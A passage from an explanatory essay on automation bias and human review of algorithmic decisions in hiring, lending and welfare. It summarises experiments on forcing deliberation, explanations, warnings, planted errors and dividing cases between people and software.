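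Polish job centres properly met only the first of these. Between 2014 and 2019 their software sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

Even reviewers who have all four may accept wrong recommendations, either because checking takes effort or because seeing the recommendation has already influenced their judgment. These two causes need different remedies.

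### Thinking before the recommendation appears

A recruiter who has to rate a candidate before the score appears can't copy the score or anchor on it. The employer also gets a record of the recruiter's initial rating, which it needs to measure the weight of advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision.

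Making a first judgment doesn't stop people from switching to a wrong answer, as some of the pathologists in the time-pressure experiment did. It also requires reading every file, which few recruiters have time to do. An employer could instead withhold the score on a random tenth of files, which would still show how far recruiters' own views differ from the software's.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others that force people to deliberate. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared. The table pools the three forcing designs and shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The middle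 column is calculated from the other two.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forced to deliberate | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forced deliberation more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On these rounded figures, it improves accuracy only if the software is wrong on more than about one case in five. A lender whose model is wrong less often would need another reason to force deliberation, such as mistakes that cost far more when the software causes them.

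According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduce overreliance most are often the ones that users find frustrating or cumbersome. A recruiter who has to wait 30 seconds 200 times a day will probably start answering email during the wait instead of reviewing the application.

### Explanations

Explanations may help reviewers who lack the information to spot a mistake, but the evidence is mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to performance. *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' 2026 update on generative AI, found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. That result is only suggestive, because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other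 ways too.

An explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In Lu's lending experiments, by contrast, explanations helped evaluators who also had plenty of information about the applicant. An employer that wants explanations to help recruiters should therefore show the evidence beside them. A recruiter who reads "Rejected: no driving licence" can catch the error if the part of the CV that mentions a licence appears next to it.

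### Warnings, training and guidance

Employers can also tell reviewers that the software makes mistakes. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played HR staff. Participants used an AI dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers had built three mistakes per job into the dashboard. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

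One group read a warning that similar systems make errors, and was told to check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 pages of detail, compared with 8 in the group that got only basic instructions. But the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants. For the first job, it averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five, compared with 4.10 in the other group. For the second, it averaged 4.39, compared with 4.46. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly.

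Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it. This had no significant effect on how much they checked or whom they chose. Each group had only about 30 people, and most participants already got four or five applicants right, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Participants who checked more chose better, but they may simply have been more careful people.

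A much larger experiment with professionals also had discouraging results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes or decided how much money to pay back to a lender, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

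About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected the applicant's grade. They still followed the discriminatory AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men.

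Neither group followed the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. People can therefore reject much of software's advice without resisting its bias.

In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the participants asked for more guidance on when to override and wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well. A bank could, for example, tell officers to override when they have verified a fact that the model lacks, such as a new job, and to accept the recommendation when they are only weighing the same facts differently. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test such guidance, and it may not be enough, because participants also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

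Training could include practice on cases where the software fails. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. Such practice gives people a specific idea of what a mistake looks like, which a general warning doesn't.

### Time and paperwork

Training does little to help a reviewer who has 20 seconds per file. An employer that receives more applications than its recruiters can read will record human decisions on some that nobody has read, unless it hires more recruiters or openly lets the software decide some of the cases.

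Limiting caseloads won't achieve much if managers still reward speed. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets favoured the number of notices over accuracy. According to the EDPS, many employees processed them without proper review.

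Requiring a written reason only for overrides can also push reviewers towards accepting the recommendation. A bank could require a reason for both decisions or for neither. If every acceptance needed a reason, reviewers would soon just write "agree with score", so it may work better to require reasons for a random sample of acceptances and overrides.

Using the same form to accept or override a recommendation doesn't remove the fear of blame. Research that Kupfer and colleagues cite suggests that people perform better when they have to answer for how they decided, but not when they have to answer for the result. A bank could apply this by judging an override on what the officer checked and knew at the time, even if the borrower later defaults. The EDPS similarly warns against making reviewers scapegoats. It recommends that organisations respond to a failure by examining the workload, alerts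 and procedures that led to it.

### Planted errors

When software is nearly always right, reviewers lose the habit of looking for mistakes. Airport screeners have the same problem because they rarely see a real weapon. The EDPS describes a technique called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them.

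A lender could do the same with fictional loan files that contain a known mistake. Suppose it plants 50 in a month and officers catch 20, or 40%. If they also caught 12 real mistakes, there were probably about 30 real mistakes in total, so they missed about 18. With only 50 planted files, this estimate is rough, and the number missed could easily be between 10 and 33. It also assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. The lender needs some fictional files with correct recommendations too, since an officer who overrides everything would catch every mistake.

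Planted errors also make it cheaper to reward checking. In the earlier example, the reviewer values the effort of a check at £1 and the software is wrong on 1% of files, so the employer has to pay a bonus of at least £100 on nearly every file. If the employer plants errors in 5% of files, a bonus of £20 for each one caught is enough. For 1,000 files, that costs £1,000 instead of nearly £100,000. This works because the employer knows the right answer for the planted files, and the reviewer can't tell which files those are.

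Fictional files can also measure influence, if officers get identical copies with opposite recommendations. No real applicant then suffers from the reversed recommendation.

The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, who can either check the first reviewer's decision or decide without seeing it. Deciding separately makes it less likely that one reviewer will influence the other. But if both see the same recommendation, they may both defer to it. In Skitka's study, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone.

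### When people and software do worse together

All these remedies assume that a person should review the case. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that this assumption is often wrong if accuracy is the only aim. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

People working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were the more accurate of the two, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues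 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is how most recruiters and loan officers work. The experiments measured only performance on set tasks and did not cover other reasons for involving a person. A company also may not know in advance whether its staff or its software performs better.

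*AutoAnalysis* found a similar pattern for generative AI, with human-AI combinations performing 0.35 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. But the new experiments hardly overlap with the old ones, so the agreement between the two analyses is good evidence that better AI has not solved the problem.

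### Dividing the cases

Instead of having people review everything, a company can let software decide some cases alone and give others to people. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for choosing which. They tested it on fact-checking, where an AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true. The estimates must be calibrated, which means that 80% of the statements rated at 80% really are true. If the software decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 50% and false when it is below, so its chance of being right is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. Let V(x) be the chance that a person is right after seeing x. A person should decide if

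V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

V includes everything people do with the information, such as trying less hard or trusting themselves too much. The researchers call V a sufficient statistic because they don't need to measure each of these separately. They estimated V from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. The table gives three points on the curve.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Software alone: correct | Person who sees the probability: correct |
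|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the software when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The shape of V also shows whether to tell people the AI's probability. Suppose half the uncertain statements have a probability of 40% and half have 60%. A person told only the average will be right with probability V(50%), while a person who sees each figure will be right with a probability equal to the average of V(40%) and V(60%). The second probability is at least as high as the first if V bends upwards, as it did here, so people should see the exact figure.

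Agarwal and colleagues then tried five policies on about 2,000 new participants. The table shows four of them, along with full automation.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Software decides everything | 73.3% |
| Software decides the clear cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
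| Software decides the clear cases, people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either full automation or full review. Showing people the AI's probability for their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, so nearly all the benefit came from the division. Under the remaining policy, people decided every case but saw one of three rough probabilities, similar to a red, amber or green label, instead of the exact one. They did as well as people who saw exact probabilities.

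The method assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way no matter which cases they get. This was nearly true, and the predictions for all five policies were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People without AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are clear to the AI are also easier for people.

The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In their August 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, using the same estimate of V. The new model alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people decided every case with its advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would give people 14% of cases, down from about 46% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy, only 0.3 percentage points more than the new model alone.

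Banks that send only a middle band of scores to loan officers already divide cases roughly this way. To set the band by this method, a bank would need to know how much each kind of mistake costs and whether refused applicants would have repaid. This is harder for employers, who often can't tell whether a hiring decision was right. Automating the clear refusals may also bring them under Article 22, and having a person merely confirm them might not prevent that.

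People and software can also divide the work within a case. A loan officer might verify the applicant's income and ask about a lawsuit, then enter the answers for the model to combine with the other information. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive but could be due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this comparison was exploratory too.

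### Whether to keep the reviewer

Collins found that recruiters made accurate software about 11 points worse, and he would remove people from simple prediction tasks altogether. The meta-analyses and the fact-checking results support him for tasks where the software is clearly better than the reviewer and both see the same information. In those tasks, a reviewer adds cost and mistakes, and may give applicants a false sense of protection.

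The right to appeal is a good reason to have people available, but it doesn't require them to review every case beforehand. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applications a month. Reading each one for five minutes would take about 83 hours. If 50 applicants appeal, an hour on each appeal would take only 50. Review is also more useful on appeal, because the applicant has disputed the decision and may have supplied new evidence. But, as Green argues, appeals come late and help only people who know how to use them, so a bank that relies on them still has to check refusals that nobody contested.

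Accountability is a weaker reason for having a person review each case. An applicant should be able to hold someone to account, but an officer who confirms 300 scores a day has little control over the result. The manager who chose the software and set its cutoff has much more control, and can answer for those choices without signing each refusal.

Soft information is a stronger reason to keep people involved in these decisions. The professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI could. Suppliers with private knowledge of obscure customers improved on the software's credit limits, but hiring managers who overruled a job test mostly made worse choices. A company can test whether its reviewers' knowledge improves decisions by using an override report that separates specific new facts from general impressions.

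Unusual cases are the hardest to allocate, because the software may not recognise them. A model trained on salaried employees might give a confident score to someone who lives on royalties. If only low-confidence cases go to an officer, the officer who could spot the problem wouldn't see the file. The EDPS recommends that systems alert a person when a case doesn't fit the usual criteria, for example when income records conflict with what a benefits claimant has declared. Developers can write such rules only for problems they have thought of. To find the others, a company can send a small random sample of the automated cases to people who have time to investigate them and don't know the software's decision.
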